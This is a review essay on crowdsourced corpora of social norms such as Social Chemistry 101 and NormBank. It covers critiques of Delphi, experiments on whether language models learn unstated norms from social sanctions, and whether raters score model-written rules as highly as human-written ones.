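Early collection protects some corpora better than others from machine-generated text. NormBank's workers contributed in 2022, but GPT-3 had already proposed the behaviours they wrote about, and it wrote half of every conversation in ProsocialDialog by design. The argument is therefore strongest for Social Chemistry 101 and Moral Stories. However, a corpus old enough to be free of chatbot text may also be out of date. Ziems and colleagues say they have no data on how fast NormBank will lose reliability as norms change.

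### Looking up a rule about tattling

One situation in Social Chemistry 101 is "telling my teacher a classmate cheated on a test", to which a crowdworker responded with the rule "It's wrong to be a tattle-tale." *Sociocultural Norm Similarities and Differences via Situational Alignment and Explainable Textual Entailment* (CH-Wang, Saakyan and colleagues, 2023) gives this pair as an example. The pair shows fairly well what a reader can learn from an entry.

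The situation was probably the title of a forum post. Reading it alongside the rule shows that the worker answered a question about reporting a cheat in an exam with a general rule about telling tales. Someone who read only the rule might picture a child telling on a brother who took a biscuit, and would have no reason to think of exams.

The corpus's attribute labels add the worker's view of the rule. For example, workers estimated the share of people who would agree with it by choosing one of five options: under 1%, 5% to 25%, 50%, 75% to 90%, or over 90%. A worker who thought 60% of people disapprove of tattling had to round. The coarse scale was meant to make the task less tiring.

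For most rules, these labels come from one person. If this entry is typical, the corpus's figure for how many people condemn tattling is one stranger's guess. Readers can criticize the corpus for this only because it includes that information. They can also check whether another rule about the same situation defends the pupil who spoke up.

If asked for a rule about the same situation, a current model would presumably write one at least as sensible, perhaps with an exception for serious cheating, and explain it at length. But the explanation is weak evidence of where the rule came from. Conde and colleagues warn that a model asked how it reached an answer may give a textbook account of what it should have considered, regardless of what happened inside it. Their example is word ratings, but the problem isn't specific to words.

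The model's answer can also depend on its settings and on earlier questions. Conde and colleagues suggest giving a model the same list of items in two different orders. If the two sets of ratings correlate below 0.96, earlier items are probably affecting later ones. A commercial model's behaviour may also vary between repeated experiments for reasons its users can't see. The tattling rule, by contrast, will have the same wording next year, so two people who disagree about it can be sure they are discussing the same thing.

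This point has limits, because neither the corpus nor the model explains why the worker disapproved of tattling. More generally, Conde and colleagues point out that psychologists of language have collected human data for over 150 years without knowing how the brain produces it.

Models also differ in how much of them outsiders can inspect. Anyone can download an open-weight model and keep a fixed copy, which solves the problem of changing answers. The developers of a few fully open models also publish the training text, so a critic could search it for what people have written about tattling. When Conde and colleagues wrote their guide, these models performed worse than the best commercial ones. Finding matching forum posts also wouldn't show which of them, if any, had shaped a particular answer.

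### Who can inspect the corpora, and who has

How much a reader can find out about the people behind the rules depends on the corpus:

- **Social Chemistry 101** is public, but its workers' demographic details are not part of the release. Galarnyk and colleagues got them by writing to the corpus's creators, as earlier researchers had done.
- **NormBank** comes with its workers' answers to surveys about their political leanings and moral foundations. Users must first sign an agreement that they will not treat the norms as advice or use them for mockery, discrimination or hate speech.
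- **The Commonsense Norm Bank** is available through a request form. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, in *An Empirical Investigation of Machines' Capabilities for Moral Judgment*, publish the code for Delphi, but anyone who wants the trained model has to write to Jiang.

Even the summary figures for Social Chemistry 101 give some idea of whose judgments it records. According to CH-Wang and colleagues, 55% of its workers were women, 94% had spent ten years or more in the United States, and 47% considered themselves middle class, so the tattling rule shouldn't be read as a finding about people in general.

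The full details let Galarnyk and colleagues ask whose views models resemble. They took the 400 rules that had 50 labels each, from 100 workers in total, and had 11 models guess how many people would agree with each rule. They then measured how many steps each model's answer was, on the five-option scale, from the most common answer in each demographic group.

All 11 models came closest to people who had never married and to people without children, and nine came closest to those under 30. Galarnyk and colleagues conclude that models lean towards younger and better-off adults. The income finding is less certain because eight models were closest to people earning $75,000 to $100,000 a year, but the other three, including GPT-4o, were closest to those earning under $30,000. Dividing a hundred people by income also leaves few in each group, and the models date from 2024 or earlier. Still, nobody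 could have studied this question with the public files alone.

Ziems and colleagues go further than disclosure by encouraging people who use NormBank to give those affected by a norm "auditing control" over it. About 24% of the corpus's norms mention an identity attribute such as gender, religion, ethnicity or age. Each attribute has its own field, so a program can pull out every norm about a particular religion and send the list to people who practise it. With free-text rules, somebody would have to guess all the ways a worker might have referred to that religion.

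One of their examples shows what such reviewers could contribute. A worker who seemed to know the Cambodian ceremony of Pithi Srang Preah labelled honouring one's ancestors as normal for Cambodians at their New Year, but another, who did not know the custom, labelled it unexpected. A Cambodian reader could settle the disagreement in a few seconds.

Most cases would be harder. The paper describes the proposal in one sentence and doesn't explain who counts as affected, how they would exercise control, or what happens when they disagree. Baristas and their customers, for example, are both affected by the norm on drinking coffee behind the counter. The proposal can also conflict with the aim of describing what people expect, because letting the people affected by a widespread prejudice delete it would make the record kinder but less accurate.

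Being able to inspect a corpus does little good if no one does it, and the checks described in these papers are partial. Ziems and colleagues audited NormBank three times during collection, with samples of 250 annotations, to check that the workers were doing their job. Outside raters later marked only about half of a sample as fully correct. Ziems and colleagues attributed the disagreement partly to differences in age, profession and worldview, which makes it hard to know what would count as a correction. Galarnyk and colleagues used the Social Chemistry labels to study models and accepted the rules as given. These projects show that people do inspect the corpora, but none set out to correct the published entries.

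An audit also can't show how a model will answer new questions, so people have to test the model. Delphi's creators trained it to judge situations that are not in the Commonsense Norm Bank, so reviewers could approve every judgment in the data and still not know how Delphi would answer a new question. Ziems and colleagues report that Delphi considered breathing heavily inappropriate, although athletes on a running track do it all the time. A reader who searched the training data for the entry that caused this answer might find nothing wrong.

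### American rules and Chinese answers

The tattling example comes from a project that used Social Chemistry 101 as a record of American norms and set it beside a Chinese one. CH-Wang and colleagues took the Chinese side from Zhihu, a large question-and-answer site where people ask things like how to respond politely to news of a funeral. They worked in four steps:

1. They translated every situation in Social Chemistry 101 and entered it in Zhihu's search function, which yielded 508,681 different questions with answers. A language model that represents sentences from different languages on a common scale then matched situations to questions, and 3,069 pairs were similar enough to keep. In a sample of 100, about 80% were correct matches.
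2. GPT-3 turned the most upvoted answer to each question into rules of thumb, after seeing two worked examples. For the question about the funeral, one rule is that it is appropriate to pat the bereaved person on the back.
3. GPT-3 picked the Chinese rule most relevant to each American one, decided whether the two agreed, and explained why.
4. Three people with at least ten years' experience of both cultures checked and edited the results.

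| Relation | Pairs | American rule | Chinese rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 1,059 (35%) | You should be proud of people and not jealous of them | It is not appropriate to be jealous of your best friend |
| Contradiction | 432 (14%) | It's wrong to be a tattle-tale | It is not wrong to report a cheating student to the teacher |
| No relation | 1,578 (51%) | | |

Of the related pairs, 29% conflicted. CH-Wang and colleagues sorted the situations and the rules into ten topics each and found that conflicts were more common in topics such as family discord, separation and loss of trust. They link this to research on the sharper distinction in Chinese culture between one's own circle and outsiders, and on the exceptions people make to keep the peace within a family.

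The correlations range from 0.04 to 0.07, so a situation's topic barely predicts whether its rules will conflict. With 20 topics tested, about one would pass the usual significance threshold by chance. Five passed, which is more than expected but not enough to support much theory.

The two groups being compared also differ in more than nationality. Paid workers wrote the American rules in response to strangers' problems, while the Chinese rules come from volunteers on Zhihu whose answers proved popular. CH-Wang and colleagues report that more than 80% of Zhihu's users are middle class, while 47% of Social Chemistry workers described themselves that way. Zhihu also moderates its content under Chinese censorship law, and taking only the top answer leaves out minority views.

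The example of a contradiction is open to dispute, because an American parent could easily believe both that children shouldn't be tattle-tales and that a pupil may report a cheat. The American rule is general and the Chinese one is specific, so some of the 432 conflicts may come from how broadly someone phrased a rule. A reader can raise this objection because the record includes both rules and the situation. If CH-Wang and colleagues had asked a model how Americans and Chinese differ on tattling, they would have had one answer and nothing to compare it with.

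They relied on GPT-3 for much of the labour, but it made errors. About 5% of the rules it extracted had no basis in the Chinese answers. Its labels for whether two rules agreed were wrong in 38.1% of cases, and the three human checkers corrected them. A current model would surely do better, but measuring the improvement would require people who know both cultures.

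## The case that fixed lists of norms are the wrong thing to build

Some critics reject the idea that somebody should compile norms, which supporters of both human-written and model-written norms accept. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, object to turning a crowd's judgments into moral verdicts. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and her co-authors object to storing norms at all. They hold that a norm is whatever a community currently enforces, so a machine has to learn it on the spot.

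### From survey to verdict

Talat and colleagues use Delphi and the Commonsense Norm Bank as their case study and begin with the data. Delphi's input is a line of text about a situation, and that text can be ambiguous. Delphi ranked "stabbing someone with a cheeseburger" as more acceptable than stabbing someone over a cheeseburger, but "with a cheeseburger" could describe the victim or the weapon. Text also leaves out context that can change people's moral judgments. In one experiment they cite, participants resolved moral dilemmas differently in virtual reality than in writing.

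Many of the judgments aren't moral ones. Delphi's verdict on drinking soy milk with a soy allergy is "It's bad", which is sound health advice rather than a moral judgment. Its answer on drinking coffee is "you shouldn't" for both Mormons and pregnant women, although the first case concerns a religious rule and the second a health risk. Social Chemistry 101 labels ethics separately from convention and advice, but Delphi's classifier sorts actions only into good, bad and discretionary. Jiang and colleagues deliberately combined the different kinds of norm, agreeing with psychologists who see no coherent line between moral and conventional ones.

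Even if the data had none of these faults, training would minimize −Σ log *p*(*j* | *s*), where *s* is the description of a situation and *j* is a worker's judgment of it. At best, *p* would match the spread of answers from a poll of the same population taken at the same time. Talat and colleagues accept that such a corpus might be useful for describing a population's ethical views. They ask only that its makers justify it as social scientists would any new method, by comparing it with surveys, fieldwork and experiments.

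Their main objection is that Delphi turns a description of workers' opinions into a prescription when it answers a user. It outputs "It's wrong" rather than "Most of the workers disapprove of this," and calling the model descriptive doesn't change that. The difference matters most where workers disagree. A survey should record that some people condemn recreational drugs and others don't, but a moral code that both forbids and allows them contradicts itself.

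Averaging would remove the contradictions, but Talat and colleagues think it treats ethics as the wrong kind of question. They recall a contest to guess the weight of an ox, in which the average guess was very close. Anyone could check that answer by weighing the ox, but moral questions have no such check, and a majority can be wrong, as they believe it is in the parts of Europe where most people hold anti-Roma views. Societies have changed their minds about slavery and homosexuality through dissent and debate. Talat and colleagues call a model that issues the average verdict "populism without democracy" because it appeals to the majority and gives nobody a way to argue back.

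It is also unclear who is responsible for Delphi's verdicts. Crowdworkers can in principle defend their own judgments, but they don't control the new ones Delphi derives from them. The model can't be responsible for anything, and its output is not the stated position of any person or company. Talat and colleagues conclude that such systems are unsafe no matter how accurate they become. They would rather have engineers build in specific protections, like seat belts, which prevent injuries without any ethical reasoning. They also want the norms behind a system to be transparent and open to dispute, and people to be accountable for its decisions.

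This argument is strong against Delphi but much weaker against Social Chemistry 101, a public file of rules of thumb that readers can dispute and that aren't verdicts on anyone. The argument does count against scoring a model by its agreement with the crowd, if the scorer treats agreement as moral correctness. It applies equally to a chatbot that learned its norms from web text and tells a user that something is wrong, and the source of that verdict is even harder to find.

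### The reply from Delphi's makers

Jiang and colleagues responded in the 2025 journal version of their paper, where they cite the critique for the view that deep moral disagreement makes it futile to teach morality to machines. They reply that there may be enough consensus to teach, because research in law, anthropology, psychology and philosophy finds important similarities between people's moral systems.

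That answers only part of the critique, because a consensus can be a shared prejudice, and finding one doesn't settle who is accountable for acting on it. Jiang and colleagues come closer to the main objection elsewhere in the paper, where they say that they designed Delphi to predict people's judgments and not to prescribe a moral truth, that they release the Norm Bank without endorsing its contents, and that Delphi is not ready to guide anyone's decisions. But they also use Delphi to pick the most morally positive sentences for a story-writing model, so its predictions work as prescriptions for what that model writes.

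Delphi's makers concede that crowds have biases, and they turn to the philosopher John Rawls for a remedy. In 1951 Rawls proposed looking for patterns in many people's moral judgments. He later argued that principles of justice must also correct those judgments. The philosophers Colin Allen and Brett Karlan, writing for the Carnegie Council soon after Delphi's release, had complained that its makers ignored two decades of scholarship on why neither judgments nor principles are enough alone. The journal version of the Delphi paper adopts much the same position and cites a book that Allen co-wrote. Allen and Karlan also worried that some users would grant Delphi moral authority despite the disclaimers, and the revision can do little to prevent that.

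One of the paper's own tests shows how easily description and prescription get confused. Jiang and colleagues combined 38 human rights with 213 social identities to make 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi failed to affirm the right in 1.3% of cases. When the researchers changed the wording to say people *should* have the right, the figure fell to 0.2%. The original wording can mean either that poor people are entitled to own property or that they can in practice, and a model trained on people's remarks about the world may well mix up the two.

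To correct the biases, Delphi's developers collected crowdworkers' answers to 78,131 questions from its public demo, many of them about race, gender and other identities. Retraining on these answers cut the failures to 0.7% with the original wording and 0.1% with "should". In another version, they added rules based on ten moral principles from the philosopher Bernard Gert. Both remedies depend on researchers deciding where the crowd needs correcting. Critics can at least dispute those decisions because they are published, which is part of what Talat and colleagues asked for.

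### Norms as what a community enforces

Hadfield's objection would hold even if nobody used a corpus to issue verdicts. She, Rakshit Trivedi and Dylan Hadfield-Menell set out the theory behind it in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. In their account, a group has a norm when its members agree on which behaviour is punishable and actually punish it. The punishment can be as mild as mockery or a refusal to do business. If people stop punishing the behaviour, the norm lapses, even if it is still written in a rulebook.

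A list therefore captures a community's norms at one moment, and they write that efforts to elicit and encode norms in AI "will almost surely fail". *Alignment is social* (Hadfield, 2025) makes a similar point about constitutions and other static documents. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) gives the reasons in more detail. Norms cover almost every behaviour, vary between groups and can shift quickly. Many are also arbitrary, like dress codes and greetings, so nobody could derive them from general principles. The paper cites Social Chemistry 101 and Moral Stories among the work that treats norms as stable.

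Rules also leave gaps. The essay describes an AI agent told to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website. The agent might have to decide whether to employ a felon in a warehouse, or whether to market pregnancy vitamins to minors, and its owner could never list all such questions in advance. The agent would need what Hadfield calls **normative competence**, the ability to detect social sanctions, work out which behaviour caused them, and adjust.

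### A newcomer to the debate

Wynn and colleagues tested this ability by placing a newcomer with two agents that would talk to it only if it followed an unstated rule. The newcomer was Gemma-3 4B, a small Google model, and the other two were copies of GPT-5 nano. They debated difficult multiple-choice questions over three rounds. If the newcomer's latest message followed the rule, the others shared their answers and reasoning. Otherwise, they replied "No response." Getting the others to talk improved the newcomer's accuracy, so it had a reason to learn the rule.

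The experiment used 48 deliberately silly rules so that a model could not recall them from pretraining. Some required an emoji or a fixed number of words, and others required an invented word, such as "drendal" in place of "and". In each run of 50 questions, the newcomer mostly watched at first and gradually took part more.

When the newcomer had only a memory of its last ten debates, its accuracy on the questions stayed below 0.3, and it largely failed to follow the rules even with Claude Sonnet powering it. This is a harsh test, though, because the published prompt tells the newcomer to find constructive ways to restart a stalled discussion but doesn't mention that there might be a rule to discover.

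Wynn and colleagues then added a separate component, which they call a normative module, to edit the newcomer's draft before it went out. They tried four designs:

- **Direct Edit** rewrites the draft to resemble the other agents' past messages, without stating a rule.
- **Infer + Edit** first describes the rule in a sentence or two, then edits the draft to fit.
- **Theory of Mind** keeps a running estimate of what each agent believes the rule to be.
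- **Contrastive** compares messages that followed the rule with messages that met a refusal.

Direct Edit was the most reliable, with an average rule-following rate of 61.4%. Infer + Edit ranged from 5.9% with the model Qwen3 8B to 63.3% with Gemma 4 31B. Across all four designs, Gemma 4 31B averaged 68.5%, Qwen3 8B 35.8% and GPT-5 nano 34.5%. The kind of rule mattered about as much as the model:

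| Kind of rule | Example | Average rate of following it |
|---|---|---|
| Small local addition | Include a check mark | 60.8% |
| Minimum count | Use "AI" at least three times | 41.8% |
| Control of the whole message | Write fewer than 30 words | 31.7% |
| Substitution | Write "drendal" for "and" | 30.1% |
| Exact count | Use "true" exactly twice | 17.2% |

Some of these failures probably have little to do with learning norms. A model can learn that "true" must appear exactly twice and still miscount. The Contrastive module's editing prompt also specifies plain text with no special characters, although a third of the rules require a symbol or an emoji. Oddly, with Qwen3 8B, Direct Edit followed the rule to open messages with "gramblix" 62% of the time, but the equivalent rule for "zorbax" only 1.6% of the time.

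The more telling experiment gave individual agents habits that nobody enforced. In one run, the rule was to include a lightning-bolt emoji, while individual agents habitually used a star symbol, the word "side" or the invented word "velmish". The Theory of Mind module concluded that every message needed all four. In general, the better a newcomer followed the real rule, the more irrelevant habits it copied. The modules that took refusals into account copied somewhat fewer.

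Copying everything is a reasonable strategy when it has no downside. It gets the newcomer into the conversation, and a person in a new office might do the same for a week. Wynn and colleagues gave copying a downside by capping messages at 200 words and giving the other agents long-winded habits, such as opening with a Shakespearean sonnet. They told the newcomer and its module about the cap. Preschool children copy pointless actions less when copying has a downside. The models mostly kept copying, and even with Gemma 4 31B, both accuracy and rule-following fell by more than 50%. Wynn and colleagues conclude that the models imitate behaviour without working out which parts the group enforces.

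### Stronger models in a grid world

Most of those models were small, so the experiment provides little evidence about frontier models. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which Hadfield also co-authored, tested stronger ones. A newcomer moves around a simulated café, shop or similar place with five to nine other agents, under one of 50 arbitrary norms, such as which door to use or what shape a queue should take. Agents can break the norm, but a red X then marks the offender for everyone to see. After 200 steps of watching and acting, the newcomer has to reach two goals in new episodes without ever breaking the norm.

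| Newcomer | Goals reached | Both goals, no violations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.7% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.3% | 44.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.3% | 24.0% |
| Best human result for each norm | 100% | 88.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the norm in its instructions | 99.7% | 90.7% |

The human figure overstates how well a typical person does, because about four people attempted each norm and only the best result counts. Even so, the models missed a lot of evidence, learning mainly from their own penalties and hardly at all from watching others comply. GPT-5.6 Sol once held a false belief about keeping its distance from another social group while other agents made 173 moves that contradicted it, and dropped the belief only after it was penalized itself.

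Li and colleagues found better results on irrelevant habits. For the eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had mastered, they gave all the other agents an unrelated habit. The model still scored 100% on six of the eight and never mistook the habit for the norm. Indiscriminate copying may therefore be more of a problem for smaller models, though the two tasks differ too much to be sure.

### Does poor learning count against a written record?

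These experiments show that models learn unfamiliar norms poorly from observation. The researchers deliberately excluded familiar norms, so the results don't show that stored norms are useless in familiar situations. None of the experiments tested whether giving a model a list of everyday rules improves its behavior at, for example, a funeral. Li and colleagues themselves call datasets such as Social Chemistry 101 valuable for testing knowledge that a model already has.

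The results could even support keeping a record of norms, since an agent that can't work out a rule by watching would need it written down. Neither paper draws this inference, but it fits the last row of the table, where GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate more than doubled when it had the norm in writing. The Knight essay comes close when it calls for institutions that would give AI agents access, at the moment they act, to the classifications a community is using. It also accepts that asking a group's members is one way to discover its norms, and the makers of the corpora did roughly that.

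However, the rule that helped GPT-5.6 Sol was the exact one then in force in that community. A corpus crowdsourced in 2020 doesn't include which door to use in an imaginary café. It can at most supply a default, such as not interrupting people, for an agent to revise when it encounters local custom. The default could also do harm if the agent fails to revise it, as GPT-5.6 Sol failed to revise its false belief. How often this would happen depends partly on how fast everyday norms change, and the studies that Wynn and colleagues cite for rapid change are mostly experiments in which groups form a convention from scratch.

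The objection that Talat and colleagues raised also applies to learning from sanctions. An agent that adopts whatever its neighbours enforce would learn to shun Roma where the neighbours do. The essay limits its proposal to democratic societies and fair punishment, but an agent can't learn what is fair just by watching who gets punished. It would also be hard to contest what the agent had learned. Direct Edit, for example, is the most reliable of the four modules, but it never states a rule.

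## What it shows when raters score generated rules as highly as human ones

A model can only replace a corpus if it writes rules about as well as people do. The usual evidence for this is **rater parity**, meaning that people who rate rules one at a time give a model's rules about the same scores as human ones. In the two studies that come closest to testing this for social norms, the overall scores were close or slightly favoured the model, but the model's rules differed from the human ones in ways those scores don't show.

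### Rules of thumb from 80 film plots

The most direct comparison is in *Is It Bad to Work All the Time?* (Liu, Samir and colleagues, 2025). It uses English Wikipedia plot summaries of 80 films, 20 each from China, India, Iran and the United States. Three people from the film's country read each plot and wrote three to five rules of thumb that the story brought to mind and that their culture would accept.

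The writers had spent at least five of the past 15 years in the country, although most of those from China, India and Iran now lived in North America. Each writer first answered questions about five pictures of things like a flag or a festival, to bring the right culture to mind. The form highlighted the verbs in the plot and had a menu of 625 judgment words from Social Chemistry 101.

GPT-4o wrote five rules per plot under each of two prompts. One mentioned no culture, and the other asked the model to write as someone with a particular background, such as Iranian. The few-shot prompting included three sample rules, such as "It is rude to curse at people", and four bad rules, each with the reason it was bad. For example, "It's kind to help people" was too vague.

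Different people from each country, usually five per rule, then rated the rules while able to see the plot. They scored each rule from 1 to 5 on how accurately it described their country's norms and on how specific it was to their culture. They also answered yes or no to whether it reinforced a stereotype.

| Country | Rule writers | Raters | Difference in average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 10 | 14 | Human rules 0.2 higher |
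| India | 23 | 7 | None |
| Iran | 13 | 10 | None |
| United States | 44 | 25 | GPT-4o's rules 0.1 higher |

GPT-4o's rules averaged at least 3.8 in every country, and naming the culture in the prompt made no significant difference. Liu and colleagues call the Chinese gap significant but not the American one. However, they report β = −0.31, p = .003 for the American gap. That p-value would ordinarily count as significant, and the coefficient is about three times the size of the gap.

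The −0.31 printed for the United States may measure how American ratings differ from Chinese ones. A regression with interactions on four countries and three kinds of rule (human, and GPT-4o's under each prompt) has 11 coefficients besides the intercept, and the paper reports a regression with 11. If China is the baseline, the 0.25 printed for China is the advantage of human rules there, and −0.31 is the change in that advantage between China and the United States. The sum is −0.06, which rounds to the 0.1 lead for GPT-4o. On this reading, the p-value shows that the two countries differ, but not whether Americans preferred the model's rules at all. Liu and colleagues don't say which regression they ran, so it is safest to treat the American ratings of human and GPT-4o rules as roughly equal.

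The number of raters is a bigger worry. India had only seven, and at five ratings per rule, each would have scored around 300 rules, so one or two people's tastes could easily shift the Indian average. This estimate uses the 396 to 441 rules per country that Liu and colleagues report as human-written. Three writers producing at most five rules each per plot could write only 300 for 20 plots, so the count probably includes GPT-4o's rules too.

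### More local and more stereotyped

Raters found the human rules more specific to the culture than the generated ones (β = 0.17, p = .037), though both kinds averaged only 1.7 to 2.8 out of 5. They also called the human rules stereotypes more often (β = 0.11, p < .001), a difference of about 11 percentage points on a yes-or-no question.

The two findings are connected, because rules rated more specific also tended to be rated more stereotypical (r = 0.46). For example, four of the five raters who scored the Indian rule "It is mandatory to offer guests tea or coffee" gave it full marks for accuracy, and all five called it a stereotype. A writer who avoids everything that sounds like a stereotype will therefore leave out some true local norms.

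Liu and colleagues suggest several reasons why GPT-4o's rules contained fewer stereotypes than the human ones. People may be less careful about stereotyping their own group, GPT-4o may have less information about the culture and its stereotypes, and its safety training may make it less likely to produce them.

The instructions may also explain some of the difference in specificity. Human writers had to write rules that fit established practice in their country. GPT-4o was prompted to explain the basics to a computer as if to a five-year-old, which is close to asking for generic rules. The prompt that named a culture kept this wording, so the explanation is still possible even though naming a culture brought no improvement.

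Other evidence suggests that a model can write generic rules even when it knows local ones. Liang and colleagues asked 21 models to classify written norms as universal or culture-specific. No model misclassified more than 7.62% of the culture-specific norms as universal. Many made the opposite mistake, and GPT-4.1 misclassified 70% of the universal norms as culture-specific. However, recognising a local norm is easier than producing one from a film plot.

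### Rating on behalf of a country

Liu and colleagues began the second part of the film study by having GPT-4o rate the accuracy of 20 rules sampled from each country, either with no culture mentioned or as someone from a given country. They collected 30 answers per rule in each condition and measured the distance between the two sets of answers, where 0 means identical distributions. The model's answers with no culture mentioned were closest to those it gave as an American (0.12), followed by Iranian (0.20), Indian (0.24) and Chinese (0.33).

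They then tested whether GPT-4o's ratings would show the stereotypes missing from its rules. They used 338 rules, mostly the quarter of each country's rules that raters had most often called stereotypes, plus a few whose opposites are stereotypes, such as "It is bad to work all of the time" for China.

The ratings brought several stereotypes back:

- For the rule that living alone as a young bachelor is "not encouraged", GPT-4o predicted that most Iranians would strongly agree. The Iranian raters were divided.
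- Chinese raters moderately agreed that it is bad to work all the time. GPT-4o, answering as a Chinese person, most often disagreed, although with no culture mentioned it strongly agreed.
- When the rule was that lying for personal gain is unethical, its most common answer as a Chinese person was neutral. It disapproved more strongly on behalf of the other countries.
- It predicted that Indians would strongly agree that marrying within one's own religion is commendable. The Indian raters did agree, though they also called the rule a stereotype.

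Liu and colleagues conclude that training hid the model's stereotypes without removing them. The Iranian and Chinese cases support this, but the Indian one is weaker evidence because the prediction was right. They illustrate the effect with these four rules but don't say how often it occurred across all 338. Eriksson and colleagues found that models make 90 societies look too similar, so exaggerated differences may be limited to subjects with a well-known stereotype.

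Still, raters who approve a model's rules have checked only the rules it generated. The same model may produce a stereotype that doesn't appear in those rules when someone uses it to predict how Iranians will react to a bachelor's flat.

### GPT-3 against NormBank's own entries

In 2023, Ziems and colleagues had already found that a model outperformed people on their corpus, NormBank. To test whether models could extend it, they gave each one a setting, a behaviour and a label and asked for the missing conditions. For example, a model had to describe when leaving the gate open in a backyard is expected.

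GPT-3 received seven NormBank entries as examples in its prompt. Three smaller models had trained on the corpus, and BART was the best of them. Raters judged output for 300 pairs of setting and behaviour from each source, along with the gold entries, which crowdworkers had made.

Raters marked an entry as correct if its label was right under the stated conditions, and as sensible if all the conditions could be true at once. They also marked each condition as relevant if it bore on the norm without repeating something, and as normative if it helped to express a rule or expectation.

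| Source | Correct | Sensible | Relevant conditions | Normative conditions | Average number of conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (davinci-003) | 61.1% | 95.0% | 87.8% | 91.8% | 2.34 |
| Gold entries | 55.0% | 82.5% | 81.7% | 72.9% | 2.68 |
| GPT-3 (davinci-002) | 49.0% | 87.3% | 83.5% | 90.5% | 5.31 |
| BART, fine-tuned | 46.0% | 100% | 97.0% | 91.9% | 1.62 |

With 300 entries from each source, the 6.1-point gap in correctness has a standard error of about 4 points, so it could be due to chance. The gaps on the other measures are harder to attribute to chance. The gold entries scored lowest of the four sources on all three measures.

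Part of the reason is that Ziems and colleagues paid crowdworkers a bonus for every condition they added. The bonus was meant to encourage creativity, but it probably encouraged padding too. The researchers also wanted unusual situations that would challenge a model, and these are harder for an outside rater to recognise as correct, as with the Cambodian New Year custom that one of the workers didn't know.

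The extra conditions could account for much of GPT-3's lead. If each condition is independently correct with the same probability *p*, an entry with *k* conditions is correct with probability *p*<sup>*k*</sup>. On this assumption, *p* is nearly the same for the gold entries (about 0.80) and davinci-003 (about 0.81). The calculation is rough, though. It also gives davinci-002 a *p* of 0.87, and it seems unlikely that the older version was really better at writing conditions.

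Ziems and colleagues thought GPT-3's answers were often correct but more prototypical, meaning they described the most typical case. For the open gate, GPT-3 specified only that the person was the homeowner, whereas BART added that the owner might be working outside. On measures of word overlap, a larger share of GPT-3's wording than of BART's matched the gold entries, but GPT-3 reproduced less of the gold entries' wording.

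The overlap scores are weak evidence, because BART had trained on thousands of NormBank entries and its output would naturally resemble them more. The examples are more convincing but few, and GPT-3's output could also be odd. For example, it generated a rule that drinking milk on an athletic field is unexpected in warm weather for people who are not the coach and not hydrating. Ziems and colleagues concluded that prompting could complement models trained on the corpus but might not fully replace them.

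### Without examples in the prompt

Both studies gave the model examples to copy, so neither tests what a model does when asked for a rule without examples. No published study seems to have had people rate zero-shot rules from 2025 or 2026 models against human-written ones.

The closest study is by Zhang and colleagues, who gave Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model released in 2026, situations and actions from Moral Stories and asked it for the relevant norm. GPT-5.6 Luna then scored from 0 to 1 how well the answer matched the norm in the corpus. They repeated the test with SafeWorld questions about local norms.

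| Prompting | Moral Stories | SafeWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 0.798 | 0.478 |
| Few-shot, with three examples | 0.852 | 0.571 |

The examples helped in both cases, but the kind of norm mattered much more. Even without examples, the small model came fairly close to the American crowdworkers' general norms, but did much worse on local ones. A frontier model would presumably do better on both. Zhang and colleagues tested the norms from Claude Opus 5.5 only indirectly, through a second model's answers.

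These scores can't show that generated rules are as good as human ones, because they measure similarity to the human rule, and a good but different rule scores lower. In *MORABLES*, Marcuzzo, Zangari and colleagues (2025) had people rate morals that models wrote for old fables, and found that the ratings were only weakly related to similarity to the original moral. For example, the original moral of the fable in which a wolf refuses to pay a crane for pulling a bone from his throat is "Expect no reward for serving the wicked," but a reader might be just as satisfied with advice to get paid first.

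### Equal marks for unequal sets

A vague rule is hard to call wrong. Liu and colleagues showed Iranian raters the rule "It is disgraceful to kill a child", which is true everywhere, so it should get full marks for accuracy while telling the reader nothing about Iran. "It is okay to marry your cousin", also from the Iranian set, is much more informative and gives a rater more to dispute. If two writers get equal accuracy scores but one wrote more of these specific rules, that writer did a harder job equally well.

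Rating rules one at a time also doesn't measure the set's coverage, which is the share of the norms relevant to the situation that at least one rule expresses. Adding a near copy of a good rule keeps the set's mean accuracy rating high but adds nothing to its coverage.

This example and its ratings are invented. A guest arrives 40 minutes late for dinner, bringing an uninvited friend, and the host scolds the guest in front of everyone. Four norms are relevant in this example: being punctual, asking before you bring someone, not humiliating a guest, and making a stranger welcome.

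| Set A | Accuracy | Set B | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is rude to be late for dinner | 5 | It is rude to be late for dinner | 5 |
| It is good to arrive on time | 5 | It is rude to bring a friend without asking | 5 |
| It is inconsiderate to keep people waiting | 4 | It is unkind to scold a guest in public | 4 |
| It is polite to be punctual | 4 | It is polite to feed an unexpected guest | 4 |

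Both sets have a mean accuracy of 4.5, but Set A covers only one of the four norms, while Set B covers all of them. Set A is also one-sided, because every rule in it blames the guest. A rater who sees the rules one at a time can't notice either fault.

Forbes and colleagues anticipated the problem and required workers to express a different idea in each rule for the same situation. Most later tests have not measured it. Sorensen and colleagues let their raters add what GPT-4 had missed but did not require it, and Zhang and colleagues' coverage measure requires only one matching norm per answer.

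The film study could have tested coverage, since Liu and colleagues had rules from both people and GPT-4o for every plot. Raters would have had to check whether any of the model's rules made the same point as each human rule, and vice versa. The human rules would have had an advantage because three people contributed to each set, but a corpus has the same advantage over a model, so the comparison would still be informative.

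Parity also depends on how good the human rules are, and the writers weren't at their best in either study. NormBank's workers had a reason to pad their entries. In the film study, ten people represented China, and the menu of judgment words may have produced some stiff phrasing. "It is dutiful to include all of your family members" reads like a menu choice, though the paper doesn't identify who wrote it. Some writers might also have used a chatbot, which would have made the two groups of rules more alike. However, pasting text would have been awkward in a form that asks people to click on verbs.

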